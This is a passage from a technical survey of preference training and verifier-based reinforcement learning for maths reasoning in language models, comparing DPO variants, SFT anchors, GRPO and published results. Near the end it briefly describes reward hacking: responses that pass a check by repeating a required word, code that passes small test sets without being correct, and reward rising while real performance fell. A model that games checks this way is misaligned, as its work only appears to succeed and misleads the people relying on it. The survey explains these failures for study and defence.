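The ratio is then $1/f$. They prove that when the gradients overlap, one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO would, by an amount proportional to $1-f$. The margin is usually smaller than under DPO, since the quantity that determines this difference was negative for 81.7% of their test pairs. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 to limit the reduction. But the theorem compares DPO-Shift with DPO, not with the starting model, so the chosen response may still lose probability. In the three-answer example, $f$ would have to be below 0.63 to prevent a fall. They tested the method on chat preferences, so its effect on maths is unknown.

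*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but sets the weight for each pair to the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, which range from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, two solutions to the same problem both reach the right answer and score 0.95 and 0.91. The weight is only 0.04, so training does little to lower the second solution's probability. DPO lowered the chosen solution's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4.

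This weighting makes sense when both responses are good, but it offers no protection when a verifier scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The weight is then always 1, and MaPPO becomes plain DPO. Lan and colleagues report gains on chat benchmarks. For example, a Mistral 7B model scored 18.4 on Arena-Hard with MaPPO, compared with 14.2 with DPO.

The last approach drops the comparison and gives each response its own target. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that relative ranking suits creative writing, where one response only has to be better than another, but not reasoning, where a solution is right or wrong. Their basic loss treats each solution as a separate classification problem:

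$$-\log\sigma(\beta r^+)-\log\sigma(-\beta r^-).$$

This is the binary cross-entropy (BCE) version. For the pair whose log-probabilities fell by 10 and 30, the loss falls only from 1.39 to 1.36. By then, the upward push on the correct solution is 15 times as strong as the downward push on the incorrect one, whereas under DPO the two are always equal.

A second version, binary classifier optimization (BCO), subtracts a running average $\delta$ of all the rewards from both $\beta r^+$ and $\beta r^-$ to keep training from stopping too early. But the shift also removes part of the anchor, because if every solution in the dataset lost the same amount of log-probability, $\delta$ would fall by a matching amount and the loss would not change. In Lin and Han's experiment, the chosen solutions ended up with higher rewards under BCO than under BCE, so this weakness did no visible harm.

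### The same pairs with and without an SFT term

The best-known evidence for anchors comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta chat model from 2023, wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Matching the final answers sorted these into correct and incorrect solutions, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 correctness pairs. The researchers then ran DPO on the pairs with and without the SFT term. They did the same for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

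| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| The same, after the last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Adding the SFT term to DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 11.3 points, or about 150 more problems solved. The term also reversed the fall in the chosen solutions' log-probability described earlier, while the margin between chosen and rejected solutions widened with or without it. DPO with the term also scored about eight points higher than a model trained only with SFT on the same chosen solutions, so imitation alone doesn't explain the result.

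The other two columns fit the displacement explanation less well. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the chosen solutions rose very slightly under plain DPO instead of falling. Plain DPO still did not improve accuracy on MATH, while adding the SFT term raised it by 5.3 points. Since there was no fall to prevent, most of the benefit probably came from making the chosen solutions more likely. SFT alone provides most of the gain on MATH.

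Running SFT before DPO did not stop DPO from lowering accuracy. On MATH, the model's accuracy was 16.8% after SFT but fell to 10.5% after DPO, below its level before any training. On GSM8K, it fell from 65.2% to 60.3%. DPO seems to have undone part of what the model learned from the chosen solutions, and the SFT term had to be active during DPO to prevent this.

The last row of the table shows the result of four rounds of training. Between rounds, the updated model wrote new solutions, and training continued on new pairs. GSM8K accuracy was 73.1% after the first round, then 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh solutions helped more than additional old ones. The paper has no plain DPO run over four rounds, so the full 20-point difference between 61.8% and 81.6% cannot be attributed to the anchor.

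The researchers also note that their pairs came from the model itself, so both solutions started out fairly likely. They don't know whether the SFT term is needed when other models write the pairs.

### Results on newer models

Later experiments mostly agree that an SFT term helps, but the benefit is often smaller and harder to separate from imitation.

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the SFT loss into a constraint. A small set of added parameters learns the preferences, while the original parameters must keep the SFT loss close to the lowest value they could reach. The method also penalizes cases where the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's, since a longer chosen gradient guarantees that a small DPO step makes the chosen response more likely.

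On GSM8K, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 44.3% after SFT. DPO lowered this to 35.4%, and the constrained version raised it to 49.3%. A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 50.5% after SFT, 49.6% with DPO and 54.4% with the constrained version. The constrained method keeps training the original parameters on the SFT data, so some of its lead may come from more SFT rather than better use of the preferences.

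Pan and colleagues, whose pairs were meant to shorten reasoning, used a much stronger starting model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table sets their DPO results, described earlier, beside those of SFT alone and adds the length of the solutions, averaged over correct answers only:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Tokens per solution, MATH500 |
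|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 54.4 | 90.8 | 1,891 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 55.8 | 92.8 | 2,373 |

Neither SFT nor DPO alone preserved accuracy on both AIME and MATH500, but combining them did, while shortening solutions by about a third. The anchor prevented a loss of accuracy but did not produce a large gain. The differences on AIME are one or two problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each, so the MATH500 results are somewhat stronger evidence. Pan and colleagues attribute the trouble with plain DPO to the narrow range of short solutions and the small edit distance between the solutions in each pair.

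They also built better pairs with a method called ChainPrune, which merges equivalent steps from 16 sampled solutions into a tree and searches it for a correct path with few steps and few tokens. With the SFT term in the loss, ChainPrune's pairs gave 58.3% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH500, using 2,170 tokens per solution. Pairs from an earlier method, DAST, gave almost the same accuracy with the same term, at 58.3% and 92.8%, but used 2,572 tokens. The better pairs therefore made the solutions shorter, while the SFT term seems to have mattered more for accuracy.

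Lin and Han tested their separate targets on pairs that should be especially prone to displacement. They took about 4,000 of Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions, with its long reasoning mode off, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct the mistakes while changing as little as possible. The corrected solution became the chosen one. They then trained the model on this data with several losses:

| Training | Average of six maths tests | IFEval |
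|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| Only the chosen half of the BCE loss | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 84.8 |

DPO did not improve maths scores, and the rewards of the chosen solutions stopped growing late in training, which fits the displacement explanation. BCE and BCO gained about five points. But SFT on the corrected solutions gained 3.7 points, so imitating Gemini's corrections was enough to get most of the improvement. The separate targets in BCE and BCO added one or two points and avoided the three-point loss on IFEval that SFT caused.

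Lin and Han attribute the difference on IFEval to how long each loss keeps raising the likelihood of a solution. SFT continues to raise it even when the solution is already very likely, which can disturb unrelated skills. The effect of BCE weakens as the solution becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The ordinary SFT term may also disturb unrelated skills. In a separate comparison, DPO with an SFT term lowered the IFEval score from 83.0% to 81.5%, while Lin and Han's own method raised it to 84.1%.

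That comparison is weaker evidence about maths. DPO with an SFT term averaged 36.7% on the two AIME exams and AMC 2023, another school competition, against 35.9% for the untrained model and 37.4% for Lin and Han's method. Their method's average lead over DPO with an SFT term was under one percentage point on these three small tests, although they describe it as dominant. The method's scores match those they report elsewhere for only 2,000 pairs, so the experiment probably used half the data.

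There is also evidence against adding an anchor, such as an SFT term, by default. In the earlier experiment with multi-turn maths agents, the model trained without the SFT term was more accurate, although it assigned much lower probability to the chosen solutions.

### Twenty losses under the same conditions

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared losses in about 240 training runs with shared code, data and evaluation. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the preference pairs came from their own solutions to GSM8K problems.

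At 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained 20 variants of DPO, counting DPO itself, with five random seeds each. These are the GSM8K results for six of them:

| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| CPO, which includes an SFT term | 51.4 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
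| APO, or anchored preference optimization | 48.1 | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, one is likely to look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. By this standard, no variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss yields negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

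The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Given the variation between seeds, ORPO or DPO-Positive would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test. Li's claim that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point effect doesn't fit the published standard deviations. The strict threshold is also designed for a search through many variants. Someone who had planned to test only whether DPO-Positive beats DPO would compare the p-value of 0.019 with the usual 0.05 and call the result significant.

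A software bug adds to the uncertainty. In many runs, the data arrived in the same order regardless of the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training loss under all five seeds. When Li fixed the bug and retrained plain DPO with three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.6 points, versus 2.3 in the main comparison. The four-point leads of ORPO and DPO-Positive may therefore be more reliable than the p-values suggest.

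Still, those leads may not come from preventing displacement. SFT on GSM8K's reference solutions reached 54.4% at this size, slightly more than any of the 20 variants, so ORPO's position may be due to its SFT term. Plain DPO also raised accuracy from 31.2% to about 49%, so an anchor had less damage to repair than in the experiments where DPO lowered accuracy.

Short training may be one reason. Li's settings imply about 150 parameter updates, compared with up to 5,000 in each round of *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Displacement builds up during training, and an SFT term averaged over tokens starts out weak, so Li's comparison may have stopped before either became important. It also left out the most relevant loss, ordinary DPO with an added SFT term.

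### SimPO and the effect of format

SimPO was the worst variant at 1.5 billion parameters and the best of the methods that Li tested at 7 billion. Its loss, which MDPO also uses, compares averages per token:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

$\gamma$ is the target minimum gap between the two averages. SimPO doesn't prevent the likelihood of correct solutions from falling, because lowering both averages by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO also lowered the probabilities of both solutions.

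Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the average gap has to reach 5 units of log-probability per token to meet the target. A typical token in the chosen solution must then be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected solution. Few pairs of sensible solutions could differ by that much, so SimPO keeps pushing their likelihoods apart almost as strongly late in training as at the start. This may have contributed to its poor result at the smaller size, and different settings might have given a different ranking.

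At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% on GSM8K, DPO 83.9%, SFT 76.4% and the untrained model 75.8%. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a more flexible check, which can extract a number from elsewhere in the response, SimPO falls to about 80.9% and SFT rises to about 80.3%. This shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. A flexible check can lower a score if it extracts the wrong number.

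Format doesn't explain SimPO's poor score on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, where the two checks differ by less than 1.4 points. But that deficit didn't carry over to the harder problems in MATH, where SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5%. The five methods Li tested were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH. Training on GSM8K pairs appears to have changed how the models handled GSM8K much more than it changed their general maths ability.

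The 7-billion-parameter results have further limits. Li trained these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because he could not run full training at that size. At 3 billion parameters, full training and LoRA gave similar scores, but the answer format badly distorted those scores. The untrained 3B model got 62.9% under the flexible check and 10.7% under the strict one. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is about 26 problems, and the seed bug prevented repeated runs at that size from showing the normal variation.

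The more serious gap for likelihood anchors is that Li tested ORPO, DPO-Positive and CPO only at 1.5 billion parameters, and other rankings reversed between that size and 7 billion. The comparison also covers only one model family, and all its preference pairs come from grade-school maths. It is therefore weak evidence about anchors on larger models or harder problems, though it is good evidence that the choice of loss can matter less than papers proposing new losses suggest.

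### Choosing better pairs

If pairs of similar responses cause displacement, developers could remove those pairs instead of changing the loss. Razin and colleagues compared the two remedies in the refusal experiment, where DPO had made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse far fewer unsafe requests. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop. They also filtered the pairs by length-adjusted CHES score, which measures how similar the two responses' hidden vectors are. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

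Besides preventing displacement, the filter may help because it tends to keep pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, whose labels directly train the model on the behavior that the experiment measures. An SFT term leaves the less useful pairs of two refusals in the training data. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and both kinds lowered the refusal rate.

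Correctness pairs already contain one right and one wrong solution, so sorting them by type with a filter is less useful. The filter could also discard useful pairs. Two solutions that differ only in whether 90 ÷ 5 equals 18 or 16 probably have similar hidden vectors, so the filter could remove them even though they show exactly where the mistake is.

Lin and Han select for similarity. They find the longest sequence of tokens that a corrected solution shares, in order, with the original, and discard the corrected solution if more than 60% of it falls outside that sequence. With 4,000 pairs either way, this filter raised the average maths score from 50.2% to 52.1%. Their training used BCO, though, and plain DPO gained almost nothing from the same filtered pairs. Near-identical pairs may therefore be good data for a loss that gives each solution its own target but poor data for one that depends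 only on the margin between the two solutions. Comparing CHES filtering with an anchor on maths pairs would test this more directly, but nobody has done so yet.

### What an anchor cannot repair

Raising the probability of chosen solutions doesn't guarantee that wrong answers become less likely. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left out the model's most likely response, which was not among the preferred ones. DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, but the most likely response also became more probable. DPO-Positive's penalty would have stayed at zero, because the chosen responses, on average, never fell below their starting probability.

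An anchor also reinforces any mistakes in the chosen solution, such as the two errors that cancel out in the pens problem. A moderate number of flawed solutions may be tolerable. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark where a guess is right about a quarter of the time, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* still raised accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7%.

Wrong labels are a more basic problem, because the SFT term then keeps up the likelihood of the wrong solution. In the example where the judge preferred a polished wrong solution to a plain right one 55% of the time, the model gave the right solution with probability 0.60 before training and 0.17 at DPO's optimum. SFT on the chosen solutions alone would train the model to match the judge's choices, so the right solution would have a probability of 0.45. Adding an SFT term to DPO therefore gives a probability between 0.17 and 0.45.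 This limits the damage, but the model still ends up less accurate than it was before training, however strong the SFT term is.

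## Rewarding what a checker accepts

A likelihood anchor can't correct a wrong label, but on a checkable task a verifier can supply labels that depend only on the final result. Developers can use the verifier to sort a fixed set of solutions into correctness pairs for DPO. They can also use RLVR, where the model writes new solutions throughout training and they reward the ones the verifier accepts.

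Both uses end the conflict between style and correctness. In the earlier example, a judge's taste for polish cut the probability of the right solution from 0.60 to 0.17. If a right answer earns 1 and polish earns nothing, the same formula gives 0.99997. For the other causes of lost accuracy, it matters how developers use the verifier:

| Cause | DPO on a fixed set of checked pairs | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
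| Labels favor style over correctness | removed | removed |
| The loss improves while correct solutions lose probability | remains | the objective gets worse if the probability goes to wrong answers |
| Training pushes down correct steps in wrong solutions | remains | remains, but partly averages out over many samples |
| Training reinforces wrong steps in solutions that get the right answer by luck | remains | remains, but partly averages out over many samples |

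### The RLVR objective

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name. They kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a function $v$ that depends only on the verifier:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha&\text{if correct}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

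They set $\alpha$ to 10. The average of $v$ over the model's own samples is $\alpha P$, where $P$ is the total probability of all solutions that reach the right answer. The reward term therefore directly measures accuracy on the problem. It stays the same when probability moves from a correct solution to a rewording of it, but falls when probability moves to a wrong answer. The DPO loss lacks this property because it depends only on the margin.

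At the optimum of this objective, the probability of every accepted solution grows by the same factor, so no correct solution becomes less likely. Their relative frequencies stay the same, so RLVR doesn't favor a clear correct solution over a messy one. Real training only approximates the optimum, and correct solutions can still lose probability in individual steps, as happened in the GRPO experiments described earlier.

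### One GRPO update

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the pens problem, whose answer is 52. Three are right and five are wrong, so the rewards are three ones and five zeros. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the push on that solution:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right solution gets an advantage of 0.625 ÷ 0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the solution's advantage.

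All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so GRPO doesn't locate the mistake in a wrong solution. But comparing eight solutions gives some information about where the mistake is. Suppose all eight begin with 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 6 = 90. Four then write 90 ÷ 5 = 18, and three of those finish correctly while one gets the last subtraction wrong. The other four write 90 ÷ 5 = 16.

- The opening steps get 3 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77, which is zero apart from rounding.
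- The 18 gets 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 3.10.
- The 16 gets −4 × 0.77 = −3.10.

Training does not lower the probability of the correct opening steps, and it raises the probability of 18 even though that number appears in one wrong solution. It still lowers the probability of the valid calculation 16 × 4 = 64, as DPO does.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight solutions are right:

| Right solutions | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
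|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to punish |

When all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight solutions agree in 43% of groups. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they agree in 92%. A model therefore can't learn from RLVR to solve problems that it never solves by chance, and it stops learning from a problem once it solves it every time.

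GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Once a token in a rewarded solution is a set fraction more likely than when the model wrote it, the objective stops raising its probability. A similar limit applies to tokens in punished solutions. The model then writes new samples. A wrong solution that has become rare seldom appears in them, so training mostly stops lowering its probability. But DPO with a fixed set of pairs trains on the same rejected solution in every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become.

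### New samples or a new loss

RLVR uses a different loss from ordinary DPO and trains on new samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates the effects of these differences by running DPO on pairs that the current model has just written. This online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Versions that refreshed the samples only at intervals also tended to do better than DPO on the fixed set.

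This suggests that much of RLVR's advantage comes from fresh samples rather than from dropping the pair loss. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. That gap is consistent with a benefit from fresh samples, but the runs can't separate it from the effect of dropping the pair loss. The benefit of fresh samples also fits the squeezing account.

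### Scores after each stage of Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 models in three stages: SFT, then DPO on mostly general preferences labelled by GPT-4o, then RLVR. The scores of the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, show the effect of each stage. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark scored by a judge model. HumanEval+ is a set of programming tasks, and the model had ten attempts at each.

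| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO raised the chat score by 19.4 points and lowered the MATH score by 3.5, while scores on easier maths rose slightly. RLVR then raised the MATH score by 7.4 points without losing the gain in chat. This is one of the clearest examples of a preference stage lowering accuracy on hard maths and a verifier stage restoring it. But it is only one model, and there is no 405B run that skips DPO, so we don't know whether accuracy after RLVR would have been higher without DPO.

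The gain on MATH was smaller in the other two models. At 8 billion parameters, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7% and IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%. At 70 billion, the MATH and IFEval scores rose by less than a point each and GSM8K stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which inflates the gains on those two tests.

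They trained the 8B and 70B models on about 30,000 prompts. Half came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check. They had also tried DPO on preference pairs written for maths and for code, but neither set improved the skill it targeted, and both slightly lowered the average score across all tests.

They compared rewards from the verifier alone with rewards that also included a reward model's scores. The verifier alone gave higher accuracy on GSM8K, and adding the scores made results noisier, especially on the average over all tests. This is good evidence against adding a reward model's scores to the reward for a maths problem. They didn't test a reward model by itself on the same prompts, so this experiment doesn't show how well it would have done.

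Too much RLVR can also hurt overall performance. Weakening the KL penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score across all tests usually fell as it moved. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. For every model size, the developers released a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

### DPO on pairs checked by a solver

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequent-Prover* that DPO on checked pairs can still work well for models that reason with the help of Z3. Z3 is a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. The model translates a problem into constraints, runs the solver, revises its work if necessary and gives an answer.

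A teacher model made many attempts at each problem. An attempt could be the chosen one in a pair only if it reached the right answer and included a solver run that a program judged to be non-trivial and based on the problem. Rejected attempts either failed or reached the right answer with weak support from the solver. The verified-correct rate in the last column counts right answers that the solver's work supports:

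| Model | Accuracy before training | After SFT | After DPO | Change in verified-correct rate, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 | +5.0 |
| 9B | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 | +3.6 |
| 27B | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | +4.6 |

The scores cover 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem. DPO improved accuracy by a point or less but raised the verified-correct rate by four or five points, so it mainly taught the models to back up answers they already got right. The pairs came from another model, which is risky according to the squeezing account. But the models first went through SFT on the teacher's best attempts, which would have made the chosen responses fairly likely before DPO began.

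Some of the benefit may come from more training. On five harder benchmarks, the 4B model scored 58.5% after SFT, 59.1% after further SFT with as much compute as DPO, and 60.3% after DPO. It got all four attempts right on 44.0% of problems after the extra SFT and on 43.9% after DPO. The ablations don't include RLVR, so they don't show whether training with it on the solver's checks would have worked better than DPO.

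### Maths training on a finished chat model

*Magistral* (2025) describes training in the opposite order from adding a preference stage to a reasoning model. The company Mistral started with Mistral Medium 3, which it had already trained to follow instructions, and trained it with GRPO on maths and programming problems. Without using a judge or reward model, the training gave each solution 0.1 for the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer, with small adjustments for excessive length and for keeping to the user's language.

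Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024, from 21.2% to 64.9% on AIME 2025 and from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench. These gains are far larger than the noise that makes many preference results hard to interpret. Skills also carried over between subjects. A 24-billion-parameter model trained only on maths improved from 22.7% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 42.7% it reached when trained only on code.

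Magistral Medium followed instructions about as well as before. It scored 87.4% on Mistral's version of IFEval, up from 86.8%, and its score for calling software functions went from 87.2% to 87.4%. This was despite Mistral's developers having removed the KL penalty, which left nothing in the objective to keep the model close to its starting point. But a program can check the answers on both tests, so the scores are weak evidence of whether people like the model's letters and explanations as much as before.

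The developers also tested a reward for programs that was proportional to the share of tests passed. It let them use more of their samples, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with an all-or-nothing reward. They suspect that partial credit rewarded incorrect programs.

### What a checker gets wrong

A verifier that looks only at the final answer accepts the pens solution in which two errors cancel out. RLVR reduces this problem by scoring a shortcut many times. Suppose a flawed shortcut gives the right answer 10% of the time, while 37.5% of all the model's samples are right. With the advantages above, the shortcut gets +1.29 when it succeeds and −0.77 when it fails, an average of about −0.57, so training discourages it. A fixed pair whose chosen solution was a lucky success would keep reinforcing the shortcut. RLVR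 does not discourage a shortcut that works reliably on the training problems, such as guessing the kind of answer that the problem writers favor.

Verifiers also reject correct answers. When Lambert and colleagues looked for MATH answers in three places instead of one, some models' scores rose by up to 10 points. Such errors only misstate accuracy on a test, but in training they make correct reasoning less likely because of how the answer was written. Among other defences, *Magistral* describes a verifier that converts answers to a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same expression match. The verifier still gives no reward to a solution in the wrong format, even if the mathematics is right. A good deal of the early gain in RLVR may therefore come from learning where to put the answer.

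Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Mistral's developers discarded problems for which most of a strong model's samples agreed with one another but not with the reference. This removes bad references, but it also removes problems on which the model keeps making the same error, which are among those where it most needs training. Relying on a verifier also limits which problems can be used. The developers began with 699,000 maths problems and kept 501,000 that were complete and checkable, after dropping proofs and multi-part questions. Filtering for difficulty and suspect references left 38,000.

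A model can also satisfy a check without doing the task. If a program checks only whether the word "ocean" appears four times in a poem, a response that just repeats "ocean" four times will pass. Lambert and colleagues saw over-optimised responses to prompts with constraints of this type. Similarly, when a model writes code, the code can pass a small set of tests without being correct.

Formal methods move the difficulty from checking the answer to translating the problem. Z3 reliably decides whether constraints are consistent, but if the model leaves out a premise in translation, the solver gives a valid verdict on a different problem. Ganguly and colleagues point out that no automatic check can guarantee that a translation keeps the meaning. Their filters for non-trivial and well-grounded translations made little difference to the 4B model's accuracy, which was 58.5% with them and 58.3%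 without.

The biggest limitation is that no verifier exists for a condolence letter, or for most of what people ask a chat assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, and names writing as a task for which the company could not build a dependable reward. A developer who wants a model to be good at both writing and tasks with checkable answers still has to use preference training at some stage.

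### Separate rewards in the same run

DeepSeek's solution was to use fixed rules to reward answers to maths, code and logic prompts, and to use a reward model trained on preferences only for general prompts. A wrong answer to a maths problem therefore gets no reward for being polished, because the reward model never scores it.

GRPO suits this arrangement because it compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so the two kinds of reward don't need to share a scale. But because it also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a difference that may be only noise in the reward model can get as much weight in training as the difference between right and wrong. If a reward model gives four letters 3.10 and four others 3.14, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four wrong and four right maths solutions.

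Guo and colleagues took several precautions with the helpfulness reward model. Its 66,000 training pairs contained no reasoning questions, and the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. When used in training, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it, so a judge's bias against backtracking could not directly discourage it.

They still used preference rewards sparingly, adding them and general prompts only in the final 400 of the last reinforcement learning stage's 1,700 steps. They did this to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. With longer training on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Similarly, in *R-Align*, training on chat prompts alone lowered maths and code scores. Separate rewards remove the direct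 conflict on a maths problem, but every prompt trains the same parameters, so training on other prompts can still affect maths accuracy.

DeepSeek's evidence for the limit is a single training curve. The scores after each stage do show that a short preference phase is compatible with high accuracy:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained only with a verifier | 77.9 | 50.0 | 1444 | 53.6 |
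| R1 after a short SFT stage | 59.0 | 57.5 | 1534 | 77.0 |
| R1 after verifier training | 74.0 | 63.5 | 1687 | 73.2 |
| R1 after SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 1746 | 75.6 |
| R1 after the mixed stage | 79.8 | 65.9 | 2029 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero is a separate model, and both SFT stages of R1 started again from the base model, using data that earlier versions had helped generate. The mixed stage raised Arena-Hard by 16.7 points and improved every checkable score in the table. Its first 1,300 steps had no preference rewards, so the gains in maths and code may have come from those steps, and the last 400 may have slightly reduced them. The table doesn't show the effects of these two parts separately.

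It does show that verifier training can lower a chat score. The training raised AIME accuracy by 15 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The same stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.7 points, so the harm to chat is uncertain.

In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of one preference-like reward. R1's reasoning tended to mix languages, which readers dislike, so they rewarded reasoning that kept to one language. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward had about the same maths accuracy as one trained without it, and slightly lower coding accuracy. They kept the reward because the output was easier to read.

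### Specialist models as teachers

In 2026, several developers stopped trying to train every skill in a single run of reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, discuss the recipes that developers have published. They say that mixing maths, code and other tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 therefore began with about six specialist models, each trained for one area. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten.

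The developers then train one general model with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of prompt supplies its probabilities for each token. Training moves the general model towards those probabilities. This way, a maths specialist trained with a verifier can guide maths responses, and a specialist trained on preferences can guide chat.

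Using a teacher also helps locate the mistake in a solution, because the teacher's probabilities differ from token to token, while GRPO gives the whole solution one number. A good maths specialist would give a low probability to the 16 after "90 ÷ 5 =" and a high one to the 64 after "16 × 4 =", so the valid step would receive little of the penalty.

Nvidia found that the method did not work well when the teachers came from very different training pipelines, apparently because the general model's responses were unlike the text those teachers were trained on. Some labs have used other approaches. Microsoft used SFT to combine three broader specialists into MAI-Thinking-1, and Zhipu trained GLM-5 with reasoning, agent and general reinforcement learning in sequence.

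### Preferences before or after the verifier

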